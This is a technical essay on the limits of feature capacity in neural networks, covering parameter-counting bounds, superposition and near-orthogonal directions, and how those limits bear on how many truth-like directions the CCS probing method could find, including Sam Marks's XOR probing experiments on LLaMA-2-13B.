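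Real networks make mistakes, so Adler and Shavit extend the result to a T that may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of the inputs, where ε is less than one half. Counting the whole class no longer works, because two functions that differ on a single input can now share a string. Adler and Shavit instead count a subset in which any two functions differ on more than 2ε of the inputs. When Bob runs T, the resulting table of outputs differs from Alice's function on at most ε of the inputs, and from every other function in the subset on more than ε. Bob can therefore identify Alice's function as the closest one, as in an error-correcting code. The bound becomes the logarithm of the subset's size.

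### From bits to features

The argument applies most simply to a network that receives m features in one order and passes them on in another. The weights have to specify where each feature goes. There are m! possible orders, so an architecture that can be set to any of them needs log₂(m!) bits, which is approximately m log₂ m − 1.44m.

For a million features, this comes to about 18.5 million bits, or 4.6 million parameters at 4 bits each. Allowing the network to make mistakes lowers the number of bits but doesn't change how it grows. Adler and Shavit show that the subset of well-separated orders has at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! members, so a network that may be wrong on a tenth of the inputs still needs about 14.5 million bits.

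They obtain the same growth for features that combine two others, such as "the text mentions a cat and asks a question", which is the logical AND of two simpler features. Suppose that, for any m chosen pairs of input features, an architecture must be able to output the pairs' ANDs in any order. An input that activates only the two features of one pair makes exactly one AND true, and the position of that AND in the output shows where the network has put the pair. Testing one such input for each pair distinguishes all m! orders. The orders are therefore m! different functions, and the architecture needs Ω(m log m) bits, meaning at least some constant times m log m.

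A network with a constant number of layers of width d has on the order of d² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, m log m can be at most a constant times d², so the network can compute at most O(d²/log d) features. At 4 bits each, the 6.4 billion parameters in the earlier example hold about 25.8 billion bits, enough to specify any desired order for at most about 910 million features.

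This limit is lower than the one in the forum argument because each feature takes about log m bits rather than a constant number. If depth also grows as log d, the two logarithms roughly cancel and the limit is about d². The limit applies to features that a network computes. A layer can store far more features along nearly orthogonal directions without computing them, although Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features linearly from being able to read them linearly.

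### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Such a limit might be far higher than any network can reach, so Adler and Shavit also designed networks that compute m ANDs, or put m features in any order, with about √m log m neurons (a neuron is one coordinate of a layer). The lower bound is √(m log m) neurons, so the design is within a factor of about √(log m) of the best possible. For a million features, √m log₂ m is about 20,000, so the design needs about 20,000 neurons times an unspecified constant.

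The design assigns each feature a random set of neurons, and the feature is active when all the neurons in its set are on. The sets overlap, so the layer can hold more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. To read a feature, the network averages the activations of the neurons in its set. The average is 1 or slightly more if the feature is active. It is close to 0 if the feature is inactive, because only a few features are active at once and their sets overlap little with this one. A threshold of one half separates the two cases.

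To compute the AND of features x and y, the network sends both to a new random set of neurons, each of which computes max(0, x + y − 1). This equals 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. Overlaps between sets add noise, which the network removes by averaging and thresholding again. Features used in very many ANDs would send signals to too many sets, so Adler and Shavit use separate techniques for them.

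In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) used gradient descent to train small networks, most with a single hidden layer, to evaluate logical formulas. In the trained weights they found the same shared sets of neurons, much more often than chance would produce. Accuracy broke down when the formulas became too complex for the necessary sets to fit, and the networks did not seem to have another method. This suggests that limits on packing also matter in practice, at least for small networks and simple logic.

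Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results cover Boolean functions, whose values are only true or false, while real networks use continuous values. Their main construction also assumes that at most two input features are active at a time. Allowing v active features increases the required network size by a factor of about v × 2^v × log m, and with 20 active features, v × 2^v alone is more than 20 million. The lower bound avoids this problem because its proof needs only inputs with two active features.

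They also acknowledge that their strongest lower bounds rely on the order of the outputs, which matters more for counting features. In both proofs, all the bits specify which output goes in which position, but someone counting the features in a layer usually doesn't care about their order.

If the order of the ANDs doesn't matter, the number of bits depends on how many sets of ANDs the network might have to compute. For example, 2,000 input features form 1,999,000 pairs. Specifying one million of those pairs in order takes at least 18.5 million bits, while specifying them without the order takes about 2 million, or two bits per AND. This is much closer to the premise of the forum argument, because the number of bits per feature is constant. For networks that are allowed to make errors, Adler and Shavit prove a bound of the same linear form, Ω(m) bits, as long as the network computes no more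 than half of all the pairs.

The condition is necessary because if the network has to compute all 1,999,000 ANDs, there is only one possible set, and specifying it takes no bits.

### Features that follow from a rule

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that networks can use this. Their network connects each neuron to a random subset of the input features, and the neuron responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether two particular features are both active, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. The same neurons work for every pair, and the design doesn't depend on which pairs will be read.

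N input features form about N²/2 pairs, each with its own AND. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the paper's theorem gives a layer width of about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, while its abstract gives N^(2/3). The layer therefore has on the order of N or N^(4/3) weights. Either way, when N is large enough, linear probes can read more ANDs from the layer than it has parameters.

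Taken literally, this contradicts the forum premise, but not Adler and Shavit, because the parameters do not have to record which ANDs the network computes. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairs readable without any training. However, the result describes growth at very large sizes. When the inputs are not in superposition, their design needs on the order of (log N)^8 neurons, which is more than a billion for a million features.

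The number falls again when the network has to use the features it computes. In the same paper, a deep network of width d can carry out logical circuits that are about d^1.5 features wide at every step. This is more than the d neurons in each layer, but less than Adler and Shavit's limit of d²/log d.

The sign patterns are a more extreme case. They all follow from one rule, which gives each fact its own coordinate, so the network uses no bits to specify individual patterns.

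The bits that choose a pattern are the signs of the probe's d weights. The theorem about parameter-driven algorithms applies if we treat the network and the probe together as the procedure T and these signs as its string. The class then contains 2^d labellings, so the string needs at least d bits, and it has exactly d.

The same holds for the larger counts from Cover's theorem. A million questions have about 2^38,400 linear labellings, and specifying one of them takes up to 9.4 bits per weight of the probe. The parameter argument gives an exponential limit for a probe, because d weights of b bits each have 2^(bd) possible settings.

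A network would need extra parameters for the patterns only if it had to do something separate with each one. If it had to output all 2^d labellings on separate neurons, in an order that training could choose freely, it would need log₂((2^d)!) bits to specify the order, which is more than 2^d bits for d ≥ 3. No network of width 4,096 could do that, but CCS does not require it.

### What "useful and different" would have to mean

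One participant in the discussion suggested a weaker premise, that a model cannot compute more "useful" and "different" things than some constant times its number of parameters. The participant added that this would depend heavily on what "different" means.

The sign patterns and the ANDs both show that parameters don't limit the number of features if two features count as different whenever they give different answers to some question. The counting argument works only if the features are independently adjustable, meaning that training could have given the network each feature or some alternative to it, regardless of what it did about the others. With m such features there are at least 2^m possible functions, so the network needs at least m bits, and m can be at most bP. The sign patterns aren't independently adjustable, because fixing the d coordinates also fixes the answer that every pattern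 gives about every fact. By this standard, the construction has d features instead of 2^d.

Independence depends on everything an architecture could have learned, but a researcher usually has a single trained model and can't tell from its weights which features could have been otherwise. Adler and Shavit discuss this problem for language models and suggest a way to show that training selects from a very large class of models, using shuffled versions of a text of r words as training data. If any two sufficiently different shuffles led to models that behaved differently on enough inputs, the architecture would need Ω(r log r) bits.

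They leave this as a question for future work, but it cannot hold for the largest training sets. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Specifying one shuffle of that many tokens would take on the order of 10^14 bits or more, but 32 gigabytes is only about 2.6 × 10^11 bits. The great majority of shuffles must therefore produce models that behave almost identically to some other shuffle's model. The parameter limit still applies, but we can't infer how many independent features a model has from the variety of possible training data.

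Requiring features to be "useful" would exclude more directions. A natural reading is that a feature is useful if later layers respond to it in a way that improves the model's predictions. The network in the construction need not use any of the mixed patterns. But CCS works from the activations at one layer, and its loss is the same whether or not later layers use a direction. A limit on the number of useful and different features therefore wouldn't limit the candidates that CCS can return, because its loss has no term that rejects all the others.

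The same participant tentatively offered a more precise version, in which the argument that explains an n-bit model's performance should need no more than n bits. Something like this may well be true, but it does not limit the number of directions, because a short explanation can have a huge number of consequences. For example, the rule that generates the sign patterns can be stated in one sentence, whatever the width.

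### Measured capacity in bits per parameter

The calculations above assumed 4 bits per parameter. Computers usually store each parameter in 16 or 32 bits, but training may not be able to use all of those bits. To measure how many it uses, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

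Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The probabilities a trained model assigns to the tokens determine how far it can compress the strings, and the number of bits saved is the amount it has memorised. As Morris and colleagues increased the number of strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings.

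On average, the models stored 3.51 bits per parameter when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision added only about 9 percent, which supports the assumption that each parameter holds a roughly fixed amount of information. These figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could store, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

Estimates of the number of bits stored per parameter vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares its result with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from training models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers of six widths to memorise random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, with capacity again growing roughly linearly with the number of parameters. For a single layer, the theoretical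 maximum is 2 bits per parameter, which matches Cover's count, in which half of all labellings are still linearly separable when there are two questions per weight.

These differences change how many parameters a given task needs, but not how that number grows. Putting a million features in an arbitrary order would take about 5 million parameters at 3.6 bits each, and about 24 million at 0.78 bits.

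But the number of bits a model can store per parameter is different from the number of features it can have per parameter. Random strings take the most capacity to learn, because no string helps to predict another. Morris and colleagues distinguish this kind of memorisation from generalisation, and note that a model may add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before. A method for addition takes a fixed number of bits and can answer any number of questions. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorisation of individual examples increased until it reached the model's capacity, then fell as the models began to learn general patterns.

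A feature that tracks truth across many subjects is presumably more like addition than like a random string, and so are its most plausible rivals, such as a feature that tracks what most people would say. Representing each one might take few bits beyond the knowledge a model already needs to predict text, so we can infer little about their number from the measured capacity.

The number of parameters does limit how many arbitrary labellings a network can store. If each of a million questions is labelled by a coin toss, storing the labels takes a million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 6.4 billion parameters can store about 23,000 such labellings, even if it stores nothing else. If a probe on that network can produce many more labellings than this, it must build nearly all of them by combining what the network has stored for other purposes.

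## How many features one layer can store and read out

The parameter limit applies to features that a network computes. We can also count any feature that a layer stores along its own direction and a probe can read back, even if later layers don't use it. By this definition, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width d, but only a few of them can be active (nonzero) on any one input.

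### Superposition

A layer with d coordinates can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. If each direction stores one feature, a probe can read any feature without picking up the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked when a network would store more than d features. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list and then recover the original. The last step of the recovery was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so let the networks discard small errors.

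One of these networks had two coordinates for five features. When the features were always active, the network learned to store the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five along overlapping directions. This is superposition, and Elhage and colleagues called the errors it causes interference. Others had already proposed similar ideas, for example to explain how the vector for an ambiguous word can hold several meanings, but the toy networks demonstrated superposition directly.

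*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates interference with five directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. If the first and second features both have the value 1, a probe along the first direction returns 1.31 instead of 1, which is tolerable.

Other combinations are worse. The first and third directions are 144 degrees apart, so when those two features are active, a probe along either one reads only 0.19. A probe along the second direction, which lies between them, reads 0.62 even though the second feature is inactive. If only one feature is active at a time, this confusion does not arise, because the active feature's probe reads 1 and the others read at most 0.31.

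### Why there are so many nearly orthogonal directions

Two directions of length 1 interfere by the cosine of the angle between them. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, and sign patterns make this easy to calculate. The cosine between two sign patterns is the number of places where they agree minus the number where they disagree, divided by the number of dimensions, d. For random patterns, that difference behaves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in d coin tosses. At d = 4,096, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016.

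Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, implies that the cosine exceeds c in size with probability at most 2exp(−c²d/2). We can collect directions that are all nearly orthogonal to each other by choosing a pattern, discarding every pattern whose cosine with it exceeds c in size, and repeating with the patterns that remain. Each choice removes at most a fraction 2exp(−c²d/2) of the original 2^d patterns, so the process yields at least ½exp(c²d/2) directions.

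| Width (d) | Directions this guarantees with all cosines between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 512 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 84 |
| 2,048 | 14,000 |
| 4,096 | 390 million |
| 8,192 | 3 × 10^17 |

A cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 corresponds to an angle between 84 and 96 degrees. At widths of 512 and 1,024, the guarantee adds nothing, because a layer already has that many exactly orthogonal directions. The guaranteed number of directions overtakes the width at about d = 1,620 and then grows very quickly.

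These numbers are lower bounds. At a width of 4,096, the actual chance that two patterns clash is about 16 times smaller than Hoeffding's inequality implies, so the same procedure would find about 6 billion directions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions* (Luisto, 2025) estimates from simulations that a width of 768 has room for between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions at this tolerance. The formula guarantees only 23.

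Discussions of superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma instead, a theorem about compressing any set of points while roughly preserving the distances between them. The lemma also implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width, but because it has to work for any set of points, its guarantee is weak at realistic widths. Luisto calculates that at a width of 768, with cosines of up to 1/3 between directions, the lemma guarantees only 13 directions. The greedy procedure guarantees more than 10^18 in the same case.

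Requiring every pair of directions to be nearly orthogonal is much stricter than requiring it of most pairs. In *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, Kainen and Kůrková quote the information theorist Richard Hamming's remark that n dimensions contain almost 2^n almost perpendicular lines. This is true of typical pairs of sign patterns (vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1), but each pattern also has close neighbours. Two patterns of length 4,096 that differ in one entry have a cosine of 0.9995, and a layer could not use both to store separate features. The number of directions also depends on how far from orthogonal they may be. Kainen and Kůrková showed that if every cosine is smaller than 1/n in size, n dimensions can contain no more than n directions.

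### Storing a feature and reading it

A large set of nearly orthogonal directions does not guarantee a large set of usable features, because several features may be active at once and their interference adds up. Garg and colleagues proved how wide a layer must be to keep features usable despite this interference. They first distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one.

A layer represents m features linearly if its activation is the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m, where z_i is the value of feature i and a_i is the direction that stores it. The features are linearly accessible if each also has a fixed probe direction b_i whose inner product with the activation is within a tolerance ε of z_i. Garg and colleagues require this for every input with at most k non-zero feature values, each between −1 and 1.

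The best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a layer with two coordinates stores "mentions a cat" along (1, 0) and "is happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions have a cosine of 0.6, so a probe along either one picks up much of the other feature. But a probe along (1, −0.75) reads the first feature exactly, because its inner product with (1, 0) is 1 and its inner product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0. Similarly, a probe along (0, 1.25) reads the second feature exactly.

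Garg and colleagues also constructed layers in which all the stored directions point almost the same way, yet linear probes can still read every feature. Large cosines therefore don't show that a layer has no room for superposition. Luisto found an average cosine of 0.27 between the vectors GPT-2 uses to represent individual tokens, far higher than for random directions. Those vectors are probably combinations of many features, and a component common to all of them would interfere little with reading those features.

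### The cost of having several features active

Garg and colleagues' upper bound states that d = O(k² log m) coordinates are enough. Suppose that each probe points along its own feature's direction and that no two directions have a cosine larger than c in size. Each active feature then disturbs the reading of any other by at most c, so k active features disturb it by at most kc. To keep the total within ε, it is enough to have c = ε/k. With this value of c, the greedy procedure finds m directions when

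d = (2k²/ε²) × ln(2m).

The required width depends only on the logarithm of the number of features, so adding a fixed number of coordinates multiplies the number of features the layer can hold. Garg and colleagues draw all the directions at random at once instead of discarding those that overlap too much. This requires about twice the width, but the width still grows logarithmically with the number of features.

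A threshold can distinguish "on" from "off" for a 0-or-1 feature only if the total interference is at most about 0.5. With that limit, the formula gives the following numbers at a width of 4,096.

| Features active at once (k) | Largest cosine | Features this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10^222 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 390 million |
| 7 | 0.071 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 84 |
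| 20 | 0.025 | 2 |

With three features active at once, the layer can store far more features than a network of that width could have parameters to compute. With eight or more active, the guaranteed number of features falls below 4,096, the number of orthogonal directions. The width the method needs grows with the square of the number of active features, so storing 390 million features with 20 active instead of 5 takes 16 times the width, or 65,536 coordinates.

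### Why a linear probe needs nearly k²

Garg and colleagues proved that the factor k² is almost unavoidable, so it is not just a result of the method's assumption that all the cosines are as large as possible and push the reading the same way. Whatever directions and probes one chooses, the layer needs at least a constant times (k²/log k) × log(m/k) coordinates, provided that k is small compared with m.

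The proof uses an m × m table. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of probe i with stored direction j, which measures how strongly feature j affects the reading of feature i. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to read its own feature. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d, because the probes and directions have d coordinates.

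A table with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere resembles the identity matrix, which has the highest possible rank. Noga Alon proved that if such a table has n rows and every entry off the diagonal is smaller than μ in size, its rank is at least some constant times log n / (μ² log(1/μ)). If d is below this bound, at least one pair of features must interfere by μ or more.

One such pair is harmless if μ is only ε/k, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of m/(4k+1) features. If d is too small, each of these groups contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. The features can be drawn as points in a graph, with a line between any two that interfere this much. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines a graph can have if every group of points of a given size contains a line. Here it implies that some probe responds to at least 2k other features by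 more than ε/k each.

At least k of those responses have the same sign. When an input activates exactly those k features, their effects add up to more than ε, so the probe misreads a feature whose true value is zero. Any layer with too few coordinates therefore fails on some input.

A truth probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, not recover an exact value. Garg and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form for this seemingly easier task when the features are binary. Adding a constant and a sigmoid to each probe, as CCS does, therefore can't make the required width grow more slowly.

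### Non-linear decoding and typical inputs

The required width is smaller if the decoder can be nonlinear. A width of O(k log(m/k)) is enough, by a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse data from few measurements. The standard decoder, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. Doubling k then roughly doubles the required width, whereas it almost quadruples the width required for a linear probe.

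Even an unrestricted decoder needs suitable directions. In the pentagon, the sum of the first and third directions points exactly along the second and is about 0.618 times as long. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, no decoder can distinguish the first and third features being fully active from the second being active at about 0.618, because both cases produce the same activation.

The linear result is the relevant one for CCS, which uses a linear probe. A network might store truth in a form that its later layers can decode but a linear probe cannot. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) points out that transformers can in principle do the iterative calculations that non-linear decoding requires.

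Vompa's main result shows that linear probes do better on typical inputs than the k² bound suggests. Garg and colleagues require every possible combination of k active features to work, including the one in which all the interference happens to have the same sign. If we fix the combination first and then choose the directions at random, positive and negative interference mostly cancel. Without other noise, a width of

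d = (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

is enough to keep every reading within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At a width of 4,096, with 20 active features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, this allows about 650 million features. The worst-case guarantee for the same layer was two. With 32 active features, the number drops to about 44,000, and from about 38 onwards it is below the width.

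Vompa tested the calculation in simulations with widths of 64 to 512, up to 4,096 features and 40,000 trials for each setting. The failure rates were close to the predicted rates when failures were rare. The CCS loss is also an average over many questions, so a few bad combinations would have little effect on it. But these results depend on the directions being random, and Vompa acknowledges that it is unknown how much of this capacity language models use.

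Evidence from real models is suggestive but does not give the total number of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them. About 70 percent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 directions. This is good evidence that some features are stable, not just by-products of the list's size.

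However, 70 percent of 4,000 is about 2,800, and embeddings typically have thousands of coordinates, so this result alone doesn't require superposition. Better evidence comes from three families of features (prefixes, places and species), which the autoencoders recovered best with about 65,000 or 131,000 directions. That is tens of times the width of a typical embedding, but far fewer than the exponential numbers that the theorems permit.

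### Stored features and the sign-pattern construction

A layer that uses superposition can store a separate feature along each of many sign patterns, whereas in the first commenter's construction the patterns were only directions for probes.

The layer can switch one stored feature on and leave the rest off, apart from some interference, but the readings in the construction cannot vary independently. At d = 3, for example, the reading along (1, 1, 1) always equals the sum of the readings along (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1).

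Readings of features in superposition also come from only d numbers, so they obey similar equations. When few features are active, these equations only require small errors in the readings of the inactive ones.

The probes in the construction can still give very different answers. At a width of 4,096, the greedy procedure finds 390 million patterns that can serve as probes. Any two of them agree on between 45 and 55 percent of the facts, and after normalisation, all are truth-like except possibly a constant pattern. A layer can therefore have exponentially many truth-like directions that are nearly orthogonal to one another without using superposition.

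### Truth-like features are not sparse

Garg and colleagues' exponential count requires sparse features. Truth-like features are active on almost every statement, so the result does not support the claim that a network has exponentially many truth-like features.

A feature can have a low CCS loss only if it is active on almost every pair of statements. If it is inactive on both statements of a pair, a probe that reads only that feature gives both the same probability, and the loss for that pair is at least 0.2. (Normalisation changes this very little for a feature whose average value is close to zero in both groups.) To reach an average loss of 0.01, the feature must therefore be active on at least one statement in at least 95 percent of pairs. A feature that tracks truth only in statements about chemistry is too sparse to be truth-like in a varied dataset.

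If a layer with d coordinates stored m truth-like features, nearly all m would be active at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much information linear probes could then recover if the features were uncorrelated and had equal variance. On average, the probes would leave at least 1 − d/m of each feature's variance unexplained, whatever directions the layer used. With twice as many features as coordinates, at least half of the variance would be unexplained.

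If features are independently +1 or −1 and their directions are spread evenly through the space, probes at a width of 4,096 would read 8,192 features with about 84 percent accuracy and 40,960 with about 63 percent. With 390 million features, the accuracy would be about 50.1 percent, hardly better than guessing.

A non-linear decoder could do better, but not exponentially better. Reading m independent yes-no values exactly takes m bits, and 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each hold only 65,536 bits. Sparse features avoid this limit because specifying which k of the m features are active takes only about k log₂(m/k) bits. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about their toy networks, where the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width if a fixed fraction of them is active on each input.

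For linear probes, a layer can therefore accurately store little more than d independent truth-like features. Choosing among 4,096 candidates takes 12 bits, close to the ten or so that Burns allowed for. A real network would presumably store far fewer, since each would use capacity on every input and the network has many other things to represent.

Truth-like features need not be independent, though, so there is still one way to store exponentially many. Suppose a layer stores the truth along one coordinate and uses the other 4,095 to store how each of 390 million viewpoints departs from it, with a nearly orthogonal direction for each viewpoint. If no more than four viewpoints are wrong about any one question, a linear probe can recover any viewpoint's answers by reading the truth and subtracting that viewpoint's departure. All 390 million features are then active on every statement, and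 all are truth-like.

But nearly all of these features match the truth almost perfectly. With at most four errors per question among 390 million viewpoints, the average viewpoint is wrong on at most about one question in 100 million. No more than 40 can be wrong on a tenth of the questions or more. If CCS returned one of the others, it would hardly matter which. The same arrangement could be built around what most people believe, and then nearly all the features would share the same misconceptions.

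## Features made by combining other features

The 390 million viewpoints needed a careful design, with a stored direction for each one. The first commenter's argument about real networks requires only a few hundred stored features and a probe that can combine them freely.

### Groups of facts

The commenter expected a real network to store facts in groups, such as the claims that Democrats believe and Republicans do not, or the claims that go with climate change being real. If truth later becomes useful, the network can select the right combination of groups instead of building a new mechanism. Each group can take a plus or minus sign, so g groups have 2^g combinations, one of which is truth.

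Suppose every question belongs to exactly one group, and the groups' directions v₁ to v_g are orthogonal unit vectors. A statement that takes group j's side has the activation v_j, and its negation has −v_j. This is the earlier construction with groups in place of single facts, so every choice of signs gives a probe with the same low loss. With 300 groups there are 2^300 labellings, or about 2 × 10^90, although the network stores only 300 features.

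The argument assumes that the claims in each group are either all true or all false. If Democrats are right about 90 percent of the claims in their group, the best choice of sign still gets the other 10 percent wrong. A network could split the group into smaller ones, but it would have to learn the split, which is part of the work that combining features was supposed to save.

A group's direction must also reverse when the statement is negated, so the network has to record which side a statement takes, not just its topic. That seems plausible for politics, where a writer's side is a strong clue to what they will write next, but less plausible for a group such as "facts about chemistry".

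Finally, the argument treats the groups as having nothing in common, and the CCS results allow a rough test of this. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, while a random combination of 300 equal groups would agree with the truth on about 50 percent of questions, give or take 3. The difference is not decisive, because a dataset of film reviews may involve only a few groups. With two equal groups, a random combination scores either 100 or 50 percent once the evaluation has chosen the better of its two readings, for an average of 75. With four, the average is 69. Better evidence comes from testing probes on new datasets. If the groups in two datasets had nothing in common, a probe trained on one would have arbitrary signs on the other, but the probes that Burns and colleagues trained often did about as well on new datasets.

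The groups probably share something, but even with a shared direction, the other combinations would still exist. Suppose there are 400 groups, and every true statement also has a component of 1 along a common truth direction, while every false one has −1. A probe of length 1 along the common direction gives scores of 1 and −1. A probe of the same length along a combination that classifies half the groups correctly gives scores of only 1/20 and −1/20, because its length is divided among 400 directions. This second probe can still reach any loss above zero, but it needs weights 20 times as large as the first probe's. An optimiser that starts from small weights will therefore tend to find the common direction first. The argument's count of low-loss directions may be correct but do little to predict which one CCS returns.

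### When a combination is a feature in its own right

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq described a similar case in which some of the combinations clearly matter. He imagined a language model with a direction for each of a thousand animals, all lying in a 50-dimensional space. The directions for 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and length of tail, span the same space, so the direction for "elephant" is a weighted sum of them.

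Some circuits in this model read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to work out that a furry animal may be a problem for someone with allergies. The model also uses the size direction for houses and economies. Bushnaq argued that no single list of features describes both kinds of circuit well. An elephant's activation equals the elephant direction, but it also equals a sum of 50 attribute directions, so a list with all 1,050 features at their full values counts it twice. Halving every value corrects the total, but then a circuit that reads only the elephant direction appears to take half its input from 50 separate attributes.

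Several commenters objected that such a model has no real notion of an elephant. One argued that it could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq partly agreed, saying that the model cannot give a rabbit arbitrary attribute values. But it can add a few attributes, such as "cute", to the rabbit direction, he said, and the circuits that store facts about rabbits will still respond. He also argued that the thousand animal directions stand out from the infinitely many others in the 50-dimensional space only because particular circuits read them.

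*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, adapts a remark by Wittgenstein to make the same point, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. It warns against relying on a catalogue of directions instead. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

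Training favours descriptions with few entries, so which list the autoencoder learns depends partly on how many features are active at once. A red square takes two entries from the list of six separate features but only one from the list of nine combinations, which favours the combinations. If a model had two sets of nine features, with three from each set active at a time, the separate features would take six entries and the combinations nine, so training would favour the separate features. Neither result shows which directions the model's own circuits use.

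If a feature is defined by its use, truth becomes a separate feature once later layers use that particular combination of groups. Each combination that a network uses for a separate purpose requires some of its weights, so the number of parameters limits how many combinations it can use. Nearly all of the 2^300 combinations therefore can't be features, though CCS could still find them as directions. To distinguish features from other directions, a researcher has to change the activation along a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

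### Exclusive-or

So far every combination has been a weighted sum. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true, and a linear probe cannot compute it from those features alone. If the features a and b each have value 0 or 1, a probe that uses only them has a score of the form ua + vb + c. To compute the XOR, this score would have to be negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive for (0, 1) and (1, 0). That is impossible because the two scores in each pair add up to the same number, u + v + 2c.

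AND and OR are easier for a linear probe to read than XOR. The score a + b − 1.5 is positive only when both features are true, and a + b − 0.5 is positive when at least one is. A linear probe can read 14 of the 16 possible yes-no functions of two features, all except XOR and its opposite. It can get at most three of the four XOR cases right, and computing OR is enough to do that. If the four cases are equally common, 75 percent accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model represents XOR.

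This matters for CCS because truth in a contrast pair is itself an XOR, up to a change of sign. Let y be +1 if the statement ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No", and let q be +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The statement is true when y and q agree, so truth is the product yq. The XOR of y and q is +1 when they differ, so it equals −yq.

Normalisation removes y, the answer word. The correct answer, q, is the same for both halves of a pair, so a probe for q fails the consistency test. The product yq, which represents truth, passes, but so does yh for any other yes-no feature h of the question. If h is +1 when the question mentions an animal and −1 otherwise, yh labels "Yes" as true for questions about animals and "No" as true for all others. If a model combined every feature of the question with the answer word in this way, CCS could find any of these products instead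 of truth.

### Do language models represent useless XORs?

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, suggested that something like this explained why CCS had picked up an irrelevant word in one of the paper's experiments. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, found it implausible that a model would linearly represent XORs that it had no apparent use for. In January 2024 he ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, but concluded that Shah was right.

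Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions. He put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the others, as in "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Each statement then had three yes-no features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. The XOR of the first two has no natural meaning and no obvious use in predicting text.

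He ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta with a hidden width of 5,120, and recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. He then trained logistic regression probes on 80 percent of the statements, using labels, and tested them on the rest. In every case he tried, the probes predicted the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

The 2,400 training statements are fewer than the model's 5,120 coordinates, so a probe could probably have fitted any labels on them, and only the accuracy on the test statements is informative. In a second version, Marks centered the negated statements and the others separately by subtracting each group's mean, much as CCS does with "Yes" and "No". Probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still detect the XOR of "not" and "Alice" and the XOR of "not" and truth. He found the same pattern in random text followed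 by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

As a control, Marks shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept the general statistics of its weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since even a scrambled network receives different inputs for different words. But their accuracy on the XOR of the two was no higher than the 75 percent a probe would get by detecting OR instead. This suggests that the XORs in the original model depended on training.

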